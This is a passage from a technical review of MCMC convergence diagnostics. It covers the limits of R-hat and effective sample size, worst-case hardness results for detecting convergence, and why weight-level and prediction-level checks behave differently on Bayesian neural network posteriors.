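average squared error = (length of the average error)² + average squared disagreement

where the disagreement is each chain's distance from the average error. Comparisons between chains measure only the last term. Chains that start from the same distribution and follow the same rule have the same distribution at every step, so this term is zero whether or not they have converged. Running a hundred of them instead of four only measures that zero more precisely.

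Longer runs make the diagnostic estimates less noisy and usually bring the chain closer to the target distribution. Running longer can fix poor convergence, but passing every diagnostic does not prove that it has.

### How hidden bias limits the effective sample size

An estimate's mean squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. Effective sample size (ESS) accounts for only the variance. If f has variance V under the target distribution, an average of N independent draws has a mean squared error of V/N, so an estimate with bias b cannot be more accurate than an average of V/b² independent draws, however large its ESS.

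Suppose that f has variance 1 and a run has a reported ESS of 10,000, which gives a standard error of 0.01. A hidden bias of 0.05 makes the mean squared error 0.0001 + 0.0025, so the estimate is about as accurate as one from 385 independent draws. Doubling the length of the run raises this number to only 392 if the bias stays the same. In the two bells example, each coordinate has a variance of 7.4 under the target and the squared bias is 6.4, so the four chains, with an ESS of at least 4,858, estimate the mean about as accurately as a single independent draw would.

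Smola turns this arithmetic into a limit on what a list of checks can guarantee. Let d be the largest bias that can survive the m best checks, given an assumed limit on the starting error. The list then cannot certify an accuracy better than

N_cert = σ² / d²

independent draws, where σ² is the largest variance among the functions considered. The result requires that some permitted starting distribution really produces a bias of size d, and Smola gives conditions under which one does. A researcher who wants to certify 10,000 draws has to rule out hidden biases larger than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

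### Proposals that rarely reach an important region

The refresh chain in Smola's proof is artificial, but *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* obtains false positives from a sampler in common use. Independence Metropolis–Hastings draws every proposal from one fixed distribution, whatever the current state. Practitioners often use it as a last step to correct samples from an approximate model, such as a generative neural network. The chain accepts a move from x to y with probability min(1, w(y)/w(x)), where the importance weight w is the target density divided by the proposal density.

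Suppose the target has 30 percent of its probability in a region B, but only one proposal in a million lands there. Suppose a second target has no probability in B and is proportional to the original everywhere else. If chains for the two targets use the same proposals and random numbers, they make identical moves as long as no proposal lands in B, because the ratios of weights are the same. Four chains of 10,000 states use 40,000 draws from the proposal distribution, counting the starting points, and there is a 96 percent chance that none lands in B. The researcher then has a good sample from the second target instead of the original, and no calculation on the output can reveal the mistake.

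This comparison leads to a bound for any diagnostic computed from the output. Let Δ be the difference between the true averages of f under the two targets, and ρ the probability that at least one proposal lands in B. Write P for probabilities under the original target and P₂ for probabilities under the second. For any δ smaller than Δ,

P(the run passes and every chain's average is off by at least Δ − δ) ≥ P₂(the run passes) − P₂(some chain's average is off by more than δ) − ρ

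In the example, ρ is 0.039. If the diagnostic passes 95 percent of runs on the second target, and 1 percent of those runs have an average off by more than δ, then at least 90 percent of runs on the original target pass with a wrong answer.

This bound implies the theorem about R-hat, which concerns a sequence of problems in which the chains for the second target become accurate while the probability that any proposal lands in B tends to zero. If neither the variance of f nor the gap between its averages under the two targets shrinks to zero, then for any cutoff above 1, the probability that R-hat falls below the cutoff while every chain's average is wrong tends to 1. A stricter cutoff therefore does not help.

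A separate theorem in the paper shows that the average over T steps becomes reliable for all bounded quantities exactly when T is much larger than the weight w over nearly all of the target. The weights in B average 300,000, so 10,000 steps were far too few. The required run length can grow exponentially with dimension. If the target and the proposal are unit-variance Gaussians in d dimensions whose centres differ by 1 in each coordinate, it is roughly e^(d/2) steps, or about 70 billion for d = 50.

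These theorems apply only to independence samplers, but the reasoning behind them also applies to other samplers. A Metropolis sampler that makes small moves also evaluates the target only at points it visits or proposes. Smola's chains would have made practically the same moves if the other bell had not existed.

### Can a cleverer program detect convergence?

These arguments leave open whether any procedure, not just a list of averages, could do better. Asmussen, Glynn and Thorisson studied this question in *Stationarity Detection in the Initial Transient Problem* (1992), for programs that can simulate a chain but cannot inspect its transition probabilities. They proved that if the chain has infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, no such procedure works for every chain that has a stationary distribution and converges to it. This is true even if the procedure only has to produce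 an approximately correct distribution. A finite simulation visits finitely many states, and another chain could behave identically on those states while having nearly all of its long-run probability elsewhere.

Detection is possible if the number of states is finite and known. For two states, the method uses a version of the chain that stays in each state for a random, exponentially distributed time. It starts the chain in state 1 and measures how long it takes to leave, does the same for state 2, and picks the state with the longer time. If the chain leaves state 1 at rate a and state 2 at rate b, the method picks state 1 with probability b/(a + b), which is exactly the long-run fraction of time that the chain spends there. Asmussen and colleagues extend this to any known number of states, but the method has to work through all of them, which is infeasible for the weights of a neural network.

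A researcher who runs MCMC knows the chain's rule, since it is in the code. In *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2018) study a diagnostic program that receives this rule, the starting state, a time t and a guarantee that the chain mixes by some later time. The program has to distinguish a chain that is already close to its stationary distribution at time t (a distance somewhat below 1/4) from one that is still somewhat more than 1/4 away at time t or a fixed multiple of t. The distance is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The program may run for any time polynomial in its inputs, which is long enough to run the chain to convergence many times.

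Even this problem is SZK-hard, meaning that an efficient solution to it would give an efficient solution to every problem in the class SZK (statistical zero knowledge). These are the problems for which a powerful prover can convince a verifier of the answer while revealing essentially nothing else. Complexity theorists believe that some of them have no efficient solution. A central problem in SZK is to decide whether two programs with random outputs have nearly the same output distribution or very different ones. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, samples from the two programs may never coincide, even if the distributions are nearly the same.

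The proof builds a chain that contains this problem. Its state is a pair (X, Y), where X is a number from 1 to m. If X is 1, the next Y is an output of program A, and if X is 2, it is an output of program B. Otherwise Y stays as it is. The next X is then a uniformly random number from 1 to m. The chain starts with X = 1, so after one step Y is an output of A, whereas in the long run it is equally likely to come from A or B. If the two programs have the same output distribution, the chain has converged after one step. If they have no outputs in common, the distance after t steps is

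½ × ((m − 2)/m)^(t − 1)

which stays above 1/4 for about 0.35m steps. A diagnostic that could tell these chains apart could also compare the programs.

Deciding whether a chain converges quickly from every starting state is coNP-hard. The class coNP contains problems for which a "no" answer has a short proof. One example is deciding whether a logical formula is unsatisfiable, since a single satisfying assignment proves the "no". Bhatnagar and colleagues take a formula with n variables and build a chain that walks over all 2ⁿ assignments, changing one variable at a time. Whenever the chain reaches a satisfying assignment, it stays there for about n^(d−1) steps on average, where d is a chosen constant. Showing that the chain converges quickly from every starting state therefore requires showing that the formula has no satisfying assignment.

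This coNP result concerns a stronger guarantee than most researchers need. With 100 variables, d = 4 and one satisfying assignment, a chain that enters the sticky state stays there for about a million steps at a time, but the state has less than 10⁻²⁴ of the stationary probability. A chain that started elsewhere would almost certainly never reach it, and missing it would hardly change the average of any bounded function. The SZK result is more relevant in practice because it concerns one given starting point.

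Finally, if there is no polynomial limit on the mixing time, deciding whether the chain has mixed is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time, and it contains NP and coNP.

### What well-spread starts and assumptions can recover

These results rule out a diagnostic that always works, but one that works on most of the chains people actually run may still exist. Smola's proof uses a starting distribution tailored to the checklist, and the complexity theorems concern the worst possible chain, so they don't show that a typical run that passes its checks has failed to converge.

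How often the checks miss a problem depends heavily on where the chains start. Roy ran four chains of 30,000 steps on a distribution with six modes. When two chains started in one mode and two in another, the trace plots clearly showed the disagreement. When all four started in the same mode, R-hat fell below 1.1 within 3,000 steps and Geweke's test detected no problem. A tool that compares the samples directly with the target density indicated that the chains had missed 88 percent of the distribution, but it requires numerical integration over the whole space, so it works only in a few dimensions.

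Roy also gives an example relevant to the false-positive theorem for independence samplers. The target is an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the proposals come from an exponential with mean 0.2, so they rarely reach the target's tail. A single chain passed Geweke's test after 1,000 steps, yet the estimated mean was still 0.78 in a run of more than 320,000 steps. But R-hat for four chains started at 0.1, 1, 2 and 3 was still above 16 after 2,000 steps. At 3, the sampler accepts a move only about once in 34,000 steps, so the chain that started there stayed there while the others moved. The theorem excludes such starts because it assumes that every chain starts with a draw from the proposal distribution.

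An explicit assumption about the starting distribution can do some of the same work. Smola's anytime-valid bound splits the error vector into the part that the checks measure and the part that they do not. By Pythagoras' theorem,

length of δ ≤ √(M² + U²)

where M bounds the measured part, including its sampling noise, and U bounds the rest. "Anytime-valid" means that the bound holds at all inspections together with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, so a researcher may keep looking and stop as soon as it is small enough.

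The value of U comes from the assumption. The relative error of the starting density at each point is its ratio to the target density, minus 1, and R² is the average of the squared relative error under the target. If the starting distribution is the target restricted to a region with half of its probability, the starting density is twice the target density inside that region and zero outside it, so R = 1. Given R and the sampler's rule, we can calculate how much error could remain after t steps.

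Smola tested the bound on five regression posteriors for which the exact answer is known. It held at all 18 inspections in each of 500 repetitions per dataset. When the program used exact information about how the sampler shrinks each error, the bound fell to about 0.055, well below the chosen tolerance of 0.10. When the program estimated this from simulations, the bound never fell below about 0.37.

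These experiments used 16,384 chains and 65,536 independent draws from the target, and anyone who can make such draws has little need of MCMC. A simpler bound that used the same draws but assumed nothing about the start did nearly as well, reaching 0.057, so most of the useful guarantee came from the draws. In further experiments on logistic regression, with 64 chains, the allowance for sampling noise among the chains alone was 0.61. Without the allowances, the formula was easy to satisfy but unreliable. Of 640 groups of 64 chains, 637 met the tolerance of 0.10, but the error was clearly above it in 198 of these, and the comparison was inconclusive in another 136.

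The bound also fails if the assumption is false. When Smola assumed R = 0.8 for starts that violated it, the formula gave values below the true error on three of the test distributions. This matters for trained networks because R can be very large. If every chain starts at a single point and the target is continuous, R is infinite. Even a Gaussian cloud of starting points gives an enormous R in high dimensions. If the target is also Gaussian and the cloud is a tenth as wide in each of d directions, R² is about 7^d.

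### Failed checks and passed checks

A failed check can show that a run is inadequate from the draws alone, without any assumption about regions the chains did not visit. If several chains sample from the target and have run long enough, their averages can differ only by small chance amounts. An R-hat of 1.5 therefore shows that at least one chain has not converged or that the chains are too short to agree on f. Either way, the run is not good enough for estimating f. False alarms occur near the cutoff, but more draws usually resolve them.

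A passed check is evidence of convergence only to the extent that a bad run would have failed it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of convergence after a pass = odds before × P(pass if converged) / P(pass if not converged)

Suppose we worry that the target has two well-separated modes of equal size and that the chains will miss one. If all the chains start in the same mode, they pass about as often as chains that have converged, so passing doesn't change the odds that they have converged. If four chains start in randomly chosen modes, they all land in the same one only one time in eight, so passing multiplies those odds by about 8. If only a tenth of the starting points lead to the second mode, four chains usually miss it, and passing multiplies the odds by only about 1.5.

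These ratios depend on how many modes there are and how easily a random start finds them, and a researcher cannot determine either from the draws alone. For many purposes, though, a researcher does not need full convergence. As Smola points out, an estimate is adequate if one can bound both its bias and its variance tightly enough for the scientific question, even if the chain has not reached its target in every respect.

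## Why do weight-by-weight checks break down on neural network posteriors?

Computing R-hat for each parameter is good practice in most statistical models, because each parameter means something by itself. In a neural network, many different settings of the weights produce exactly the same outputs, so chains can differ on a weight when nothing is wrong with their predictions. Chains can also match on most weights, and on the loss, when they have missed much of the posterior.

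### Copies and flat directions

Take a network with one hidden layer of M units. Each unit has incoming weights from the inputs and an outgoing weight to the output. Swapping two units, along with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so every network has M! equivalent orderings. If the units apply the function tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can also flip the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit, and the two changes cancel. This works for each unit separately, so

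number of copies = M! × 2^M

A network with one hidden layer of 16 units can have about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ symmetric copies of each weight setting. With two hidden layers of 64 units, the number is about 5 × 10²¹⁶. *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that even small networks easily have more than 10²⁰⁰ symmetric modes. Under a Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight, all the copies have the same posterior density. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) lists low acceptance rates and chains trapped in one mode among the consequences for a sampler.

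Other changes are continuous. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so we can multiply its incoming weights by any positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the network's output. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that a Gaussian prior removes this freedom because it favours weights of balanced size. Suppose a unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight whose product must be 1. The sum of squares is 2 for the pair (1, 1) and 100.01 for (10, 0.1), so with a prior variance of 1, the prior density of the second pair is about e⁴⁹ times lower. The prior doesn't remove permutations and sign flips, because neither changes the sum of squares.

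Surplus units again let the weights vary continuously without changing the function, and the Gaussian prior does not prevent this. Suppose five ReLU units are enough to represent the true function and the network has six. Two of the six can then together replace one true unit. If the first has √c times the true unit's weights and the second has √(1 − c) times them, the function and the sum of squared weights are the same for every c between 0 and 1. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) gives the posterior of the shares c and 1 − c as a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter (p + 1)/2 for p inputs. With five inputs, c has a standard deviation of 0.19 however much data there is.

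Transformers have many more flat directions. An attention head, the component that relates different positions in the input, has a query matrix A and a key matrix B, which affect its attention scores only through the product ABᵀ. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can multiply A by any invertible k × k matrix and undo the change in B, where k is the head's internal dimension. When k = 64 and both A and B have full rank, this gives 4,096 directions in which the scores do not change. Permutations and sign flips create no flat directions, only separate copies of the same solution.

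If the head needs a product of lower rank than k, the solution is also degenerate, meaning that a quadratic approximation does not describe how the loss rises around it. The unused parts of A and B affect the scores only through their product, so when both parts are small and of similar size, the loss rises with the fourth power of that size, much more slowly than it would if it were quadratic.

### A false alarm of 14

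Suppose two long chains sample the same tanh network but have settled in mirror-image copies of it. One weight averages +1 in the first chain and −1 in the second, and its variance within each chain is 0.01. The overall mean is 0, so

B = (1² + (−1)²) / (2 − 1) = 2

V̂ ≈ 0.01 + 2 = 2.01

R-hat ≈ √(2.01 / 0.01) ≈ 14.2

The rank-normalized split version gives only about 1.8, which is close to its maximum for two settled chains that never overlap. Both values are far above any cutoff, even though the networks in the two chains compute the same functions.

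R-hat correctly shows that the chains have not converged for this weight. The weight's posterior has two equal peaks and a mean of 0, and neither chain has sampled both peaks. But the missing peak doesn't affect predictions. The copies divide the posterior into equal parts, and any quantity that is the same for equivalent networks, such as a prediction, has the same average in each part. A chain that explores one copy thoroughly therefore gives the right average for every such quantity, even if it never visits the other 10¹⁸.

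Chains seem to stay in one copy. Rügamer ran the No-U-Turn Sampler (a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo) on networks with 5 to 40 hidden units and found that the expected number of switches between orderings of the hidden units was below one per chain. SGLD gave similar results. Rügamer also proves that chains stay in one copy if their updates treat all hidden units alike. The random noise in a real sampler pushes each unit differently, so the experiments are better evidence here than the theorem.

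More data makes this false alarm worse. In Rügamer's experiments on networks with no surplus units, the variance of the weights across all chains stayed constant as the dataset grew from 64 to 16,384 examples, while the variance within a single copy vanished. R-hat compares these two variances. If a hundred times as much data reduced the variance within each chain from 0.01 to 0.0001, R-hat in the example would rise from 14 to 141, even though the predictions would have become more certain.

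Flat directions cause a different false alarm, even when all the chains start at the same weights. In such a direction a Langevin chain simply performs a random walk until the prior or the localizing penalty holds it back. For many random walks of length N from a common start, with steps of variance ε, the variance within a chain is about Nε/6 and the variance of the chain means is about Nε/3. Without splitting, R-hat is therefore close to

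√((1/6 + 1/3) / (1/6)) = √3 ≈ 1.7

whatever the step size or the length of the run. It starts to fall only when the chains feel the restraint. For the localized posterior this takes roughly 2/(εγ) steps, or 20,000 steps if ε is 10⁻⁶ and γ is 100. A steep direction whose curvature is 100 times γ settles in about 200.

### False comfort on a cross

The smallest two-layer linear network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If the correct output is always zero, its loss is, up to a constant factor,

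L = w₁²w₂²

The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minima are the two axes. At the origin, the loss is degenerate in every direction.

In this example, both weights have a Gaussian prior with variance 1, and nβ is 100,000. Four Langevin chains start at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, and each takes 100,000 steps with ε = 10⁻⁷. The valley is narrow at this point, and w₂ moves back and forth across it with a standard deviation of about 0.002. The correlation of w₂ from one step to the next is 0.99, which gives a total ESS of about 2,000 and an R-hat of about 1.001. The loss passes these checks too, because nβL averages 1/2 anywhere along this arm that is well away from the centre. The loss trace is therefore level, with about the same mean in all four chains.

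None of the chains has come near the other arm. The posterior treats the two weights identically, so w₂ is larger in magnitude than w₁ with probability one half. The true variance of w₂ is about 0.15, but the estimate from the chains is about 0.000005. Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023) point out more generally in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks* that chains which have merged may be trapped together far from equilibrium.

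R-hat does indicate a problem with w₁, the position along the arm. w₁ follows a random walk that moves each chain only about 0.1 from its start in 100,000 steps, so its R-hat is typically near 1.7. But a harmless flat direction produces the same value. In a network with thousands of flat directions, a researcher cannot tell from R-hat alone which of them leads to a part of the posterior that matters.

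### What the convergence theorems assume

If theory guaranteed that SGLD converges on neural networks within a known time, one could run it for that long and ignore the ambiguous diagnostics. But the existing theorems assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe two main forms of this assumption. Some theorems require the gradient to be Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Others require that some function with bounded second derivatives be at least as large as the squared gradient everywhere, up to a constant factor. Such a function can grow at most quadratically, so under either assumption the gradient can grow at most linearly.

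Deep linear networks exceed this limit because their loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, where N is the number of layers. With two layers the degree is four, so the gradient grows as the cube of the distance in some directions. The localizing penalty doesn't fix this because it adds only a linear term to the gradient.

The cross shows how an uncorrected Langevin chain can then diverge. On the diagonal, where w₁ = w₂ = r, and ignoring the noise and the much weaker pull of the prior, one step changes r to

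r − εnβr³

With the settings above, εnβ is 0.01. A step from r = 1 lands at 0.99, as it should. From r = 20, successive steps land at −60, 2,100 and about −93 million, overshooting the valley by more each time. This happens from any r beyond about 14. A smaller step size moves that boundary outwards but doesn't remove it. Since Gaussian noise can move the chain any distance, an endless run would eventually land beyond the boundary.

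A chain may take far longer than any real run to escape the region around its starting point, which helps explain why local sampling works as often as it does. A proof would have to show that the chain samples that region well for a realistic time before it escapes. Hitchcock and Hoogland call for such local guarantees. They note that existing arguments might work if the weights were restricted to a bounded region, but practical samplers impose no such boundary. They also found that samplers behave differently at more and less degenerate solutions of the same network, so good performance at one solution does not guarantee it at another.

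### Drift towards more singular regions

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, August 2026) studies how a chain moves along minima like the arms of the cross. It considers the exact Langevin process, without step-size error, started at a point of zero loss, and lets the multiplier on the loss (nβ here) grow without limit. In this limit, the process cannot leave the set of zero-loss points, but it can still move within it.

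Larsson groups these points into classes by their local learning coefficient and a secondary exponent for logarithmic corrections. Points with more low-loss volume around them are more singular. For each class, Larsson proves that the process's Dirichlet form, an integral that determines how a diffusion moves, converges after rescaling to the Dirichlet form of a diffusion within that class. Inside the region studied, the limiting diffusion can leave its class only by reaching points that are more singular.

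On the cross, a heuristic calculation in the paper gives the distance x from the centre as

dx = −(1/x) dt + √2 dB

where dB is random noise. The first term is a pull towards the centre that becomes infinitely strong there. It comes from volume, since the loss is zero all along the arm. The valley is wider near the centre, so random movement across it tends to carry the process that way. In the limit the process reaches the centre and stops. With a finite multiplier it would linger there and could leave along either arm.

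This equation also shows how long the chains in the example would have needed. In the limit, the probability of reaching the centre within T steps is

e^(−x² / (2εT))

which for x = 1 and the 100,000 steps above is e⁻⁵⁰. An even chance takes about 7 million steps.

If one arm is more singular than the other, the process drifts to that arm and stays there. For the loss w₁⁴w₂², a process that starts on the w₁ axis moves to the centre and then stays on the w₂ axis, where the valley is flatter. The average of nβL would fall from 1/2 to 1/4. Before then, all chains started on the w₁ axis would agree, with nβL averaging a steady 1/2.

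Larsson does not prove that the Langevin process itself converges to this limit, or that the movements within separate classes join into one process. The theorem requires an analytic loss, one that equals its power series near every point, which excludes ReLU networks. It covers noise of equal strength in all directions, as SGLD injects, but not the uneven noise from small batches. The result makes a drift towards singular regions plausible for real networks, but it does not establish how fast a particular chain will drift.

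### Reading a histogram of R-hat over millions of weights

Some studies compute R-hat for every weight. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) did this, and also computed R-hat for each predicted probability. Suppose 990,000 of a million weights have an R-hat of 1.00 and the other 10,000 have one of 14. The median is 1.00 and the mean is 1.13, so either summary makes convergence look much better than it is for the worst one percent of weights. Those 10,000 weights may include the entire first layer, which the rest of the network depends on.

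Sommer and colleagues observed that the chains in a seven-layer network sat in separate modes in the first layer, moved much more freely in the middle layers, and became concentrated again in the last. R-hat divides by the variance within chains, so it was lower in the layers where the weights moved more. Sommer and colleagues warn that averaging over all the weights can make it look as if the whole network has converged when it hasn't, and they recommend looking at each layer separately.

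R-hat values near 1 may also mean little. Kobialka and colleagues show, using a local Gaussian approximation, that in directions where the data do not constrain the weights, the posterior variance equals the prior variance. In wide networks, many individual weights look almost like draws from the prior. An R-hat of 1.00 for such a weight indicates that the chains sampled the prior well, which is much easier than sampling the posterior. They also found complicated correlations between weights that looked unremarkable one at a time. If two weights have a correlation of 0.9 in one chain and −0.9 in another, but each weight has the same distribution in both chains, R-hat is 1 for both weights.

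Which weights have huge R-hat values is a clue to the cause. If they are the weights into and out of a few hidden units, the chains may hold those units in a different order or with opposite signs. A researcher can reorder and flip the units of one chain to match another, then compute R-hat again. If it falls to 1, the large values were a false alarm. Matching is manageable for one hidden layer, but *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* notes that searching for symmetries can lead to NP-hard problems, which have no known efficient general method. If all the chains started from the same trained weights, they started in the same symmetric copy of a solution. Chains rarely switch copies, so large values are then more likely to come from flat directions or from chains that have moved to different solutions.

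Sommer and colleagues cut each chain into four pieces and compute R-hat among the pieces rather than between chains, again layer by layer. Values were close to 1.1 or lower for models that predicted well. In the mirror-image example, this R-hat would correctly be near 1 for both chains. It would also be near 1 for a chain that had settled in a poor solution, because it measures only whether the chain has stopped drifting. Rügamer instead corrects for the variance that arises because surplus units can split the same contribution in different ways, and reports that the corrected diagnostic reflects convergence more accurately. This correction requires knowing the flat directions, which Rügamer derives for networks with one hidden layer.

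Improving the convergence diagnostics for a network's weights does not necessarily improve its predictions. In a regression experiment described in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), the diagnostics looked reasonably good for the network's outputs but were generally weaker for its weights. Adjustments that improved the weight diagnostics did not appreciably change the predictions.

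## Is it enough that the chains agree on the network's predictions?

Every symmetric copy of a network makes the same predictions, so monitoring predictions avoids many of the false alarms that come from monitoring weights. For every draw in every chain, the researcher runs the network on a set of inputs held out from training and records the probability of each class. This gives a sequence of probabilities per chain for each pair of input and class, and the researcher can compute R-hat from these sequences as for a weight. Ten thousand images with ten classes give 100,000 values of R-hat. In the mirror-image example, where one weight had an R-hat of about 14, all of these values could be 1.

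Statisticians can check convergence in function space, by comparing the chains' predictions, or in weight space, by comparing their weights. The argument for using function space is that most users of a Bayesian neural network want its predictions.

This reasoning doesn't cover studies that also interpret the weights, such as *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, in which the diagnostics looked better for outputs than for weights. The study tested priors that push most weights towards zero, using networks with 16 hidden units and four chains of 1,000 draws. One of its pruning methods averages each weight's absolute value over all the draws and deletes the weights with the smallest averages. If two chains have the same hidden units in a different order, this average combines weights that have different functions, even though the chains' predictions are identical.

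### The reference experiment

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports the founding experiment. Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on two networks of practical size, computing gradients over the full dataset. One was a 20-layer image classifier trained on 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The other classified film reviews from the IMDB website as positive or negative. For the image classifier, each draw took 70,248 leapfrog steps, or about an hour on 512 TPUs (Google's machine-learning processors). They ran three chains, discarding the first 50 draws of each and keeping the next 240. The three chains required over 60 million passes through the data, about 120,000 times as many as one of their ordinary training runs.

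About 91 percent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 percent on IMDB had an R-hat below 1.1. Most weights also had a low R-hat, but enough had very large values to show that the chains were sampling different parts of weight space. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the chains did not mix perfectly in weight space, but found no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions.

Their cutoff of 1.1 is not the usual one, because their formula has no square root and includes a correction for the number of chains. For three long chains it is approximately

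(4/3) × (V̂ / W) − 1/3

A value of 1.1 on this scale corresponds to a V̂/W of about 1.075, or an ordinary R-hat of 1.037. That R-hat corresponds to an ESS of about 13 independent draws per chain. The cutoff is stricter than the traditional R-hat cutoff of 1.1 but much looser than 1.01. Even so, roughly 9,000 of the 100,000 image probabilities exceeded it.

The same paper compares predictions more directly by checking one chain against the average of the other two. They chose the same class for 94 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images, so for the other 6 percent the predicted class depended on which chains were used. This disagreement shows how much uncertainty remained in individual predictions after a run that took a great deal of computation. It doesn't show that any chain was stuck, because finite chains would disagree on some close calls even if they mixed well.

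Other results from the experiment are evidence that the chains mixed well. For the same total computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one long chain, which suggests that a single chain could reach a wide variety of functions. On an artificial regression problem with gaps between the data points, two chains started at different random weights gave almost identical predictions and error bands, even in the gaps.

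### Which output, and on what scale?

Because R-hat is a ratio, a value near 1 does not mean the chains give nearly the same probability. For some CIFAR-10 images, Izmailov and colleagues found that the probability of the correct class jumped between almost 0 and almost 1 from draw to draw. Suppose three chains average 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for one such image. The variance within each chain is about 0.24, and the variance of the three averages is 0.01. The ordinary R-hat is then about 1.02, or about 1.05 on their scale, which passes their cutoff even though the chains differ by up to 20 percentage points.

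Conversely, R-hat can be high when the chains barely disagree, for example when they all give a class a probability near zero. If three chains' average probabilities are 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003, and the standard deviation within each chain is 0.0001, the ordinary R-hat is 1.4, even though the disagreement is negligible for most purposes. A histogram of R-hat should therefore be accompanied by a measure in units of probability, such as the largest difference between chain averages for each input.

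For regression, where the network predicts a number, researchers also have to choose which quantity to compute R-hat on. Sommer and colleagues describe a version that uses a random outcome y drawn from each sampled network's predictive distribution, which includes the observation noise. This noise can hide disagreement between the chains. Suppose the predicted mean has a variance of 0.01 within each chain, the chain averages also have a variance of 0.01, and the observation noise has a variance of 1. R-hat is √2, or 1.41, for the predicted means but only 1.005 for the random outcomes. The disagreement hardly matters for forecasting a single outcome, but it matters a great deal for measuring uncertainty about the underlying relationship.

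Another option is to give each draw a single score for the whole test set and compute R-hat on the scores. Chains that agree on the score can still disagree on individual predictions, because they can have the same root mean squared error (RMSE) while making their errors on different inputs. In experiments on six regression datasets, Sommer and colleagues found that R-hat was fairly close to 1.1 when computed from the RMSE but often considerably worse when computed from the likelihood of the test data. The likelihood depends on the predicted noise level as well as the predicted mean, so it reflects differences in uncertainty that don't affect the RMSE.

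### From 752 weights to 5,852

*Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of how differently samplers can behave on small and medium networks. The weights move along straight lines in the ZigZag sampler and along ellipses in the Boomerang sampler, changing direction at random times. In the "sticky" versions, a weight that reaches zero stays there for a random time, so a typical draw is a sparse network, with most weights exactly zero.

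They predicted Boston house prices with a small network of 752 parameters and a medium network of 5,852. To test convergence, they trained each network four times and started one chain from each of the four different solutions. They monitored the logarithm of the estimated noise level and the RMSE on test data. On the small network, every sampler except the sticky Boomerang at its sparser setting met the thresholds of R-hat at most 1.01 and ESS above 400 for both quantities.

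On the medium network, the ZigZag chains reached the same noise level and RMSE from all four starting points, with R-hat values of at most 1.04. But their ESS was only 70 to 170, and Arnstad and colleagues do not claim full convergence. With an ESS of 70, the standard error of an average is 0.12 posterior standard deviations. That may be acceptable for a forecast, but it is much too large for estimating a small effect.

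The Boomerang chains stayed close to the solutions they started from. Arnstad and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian they fit at the trained solution, which the sampler's elliptical paths turn around. A solution that overfits the data underestimates the noise, which makes the Gaussian too narrow and keeps the chain circling in a small region around its starting point. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) converged on both networks, so it was possible to sample the posterior. On the medium network, NUTS produced about 50 times as many effective draws of the noise level per gradient evaluation as the ordinary ZigZag.

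In a separate comparison with shorter runs, a single Boomerang chain on the medium network had an average RMSE of 2.75, against 2.73 for NUTS, so prediction error alone would not have revealed a problem. But its 90 percent prediction intervals contained the true price only 82 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for NUTS. These percentages have standard errors of two to three points, but the ordinary Boomerang's intervals were also too narrow on a concrete-strength dataset. The four chains with different starting points linked the problem to poor mixing. If all four had started from one overfitted solution, they could have agreed on both the price and the interval.

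### Judging each chain by itself

Sommer and colleagues object to function-space R-hat mainly because it penalises chains whose predictions differ. They argue that chains that settle in different regions are useful because each contributes different predictions, and averaging over them makes the uncertainty more realistic. In their experiments, prediction intervals from few chains and few draws were too narrow, and adding more of both brought the share of outcomes inside the intervals close to its intended value. A rule requiring every chain to make the same predictions would have rejected some of these well-calibrated averages.

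They therefore check whether each chain has settled down, without requiring it to agree with the others. For the weights, they compute R-hat among pieces of the same chain, one layer at a time. For the predictions, they follow the score of a growing average. After l draws, the program averages the probability (or density) that the sampled networks give to the correct answer for each test example. It then takes the logarithm and averages over the n test examples:

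LPPD_l = (1/n) × Σᵢ log[(1/l) × Σₛ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, wₛ)]

The outer sum runs over test examples and the inner sum over draws 1 to l. LPPD stands for log posterior predictive density, and higher values are better. The program compares the latest LPPD with the average over a window of recent values. If the difference is smaller than a chosen tolerance, the program stops the chain, freeing the computer for a new one. It discards any chain that reaches a maximum length without meeting the tolerance. The researcher then compares the levels at which the chains settled to look for outliers.

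Most chains in their experiments settled after relatively few draws, but at different levels, especially on the two largest datasets. Comparing levels also detects a failure they call a dying sampler. NUTS adjusts its step size during burn-in, and in many ReLU networks it rejected nearly every early proposal, cut its step size drastically and then moved around its starting point in tiny steps. With three hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, no chain predicted better than a simple linear model. Such a chain has an almost constant LPPD and passes the stopping rule immediately, so only its poor level reveals the failure. Sommer and colleagues solved the problem by starting the chains from trained networks.

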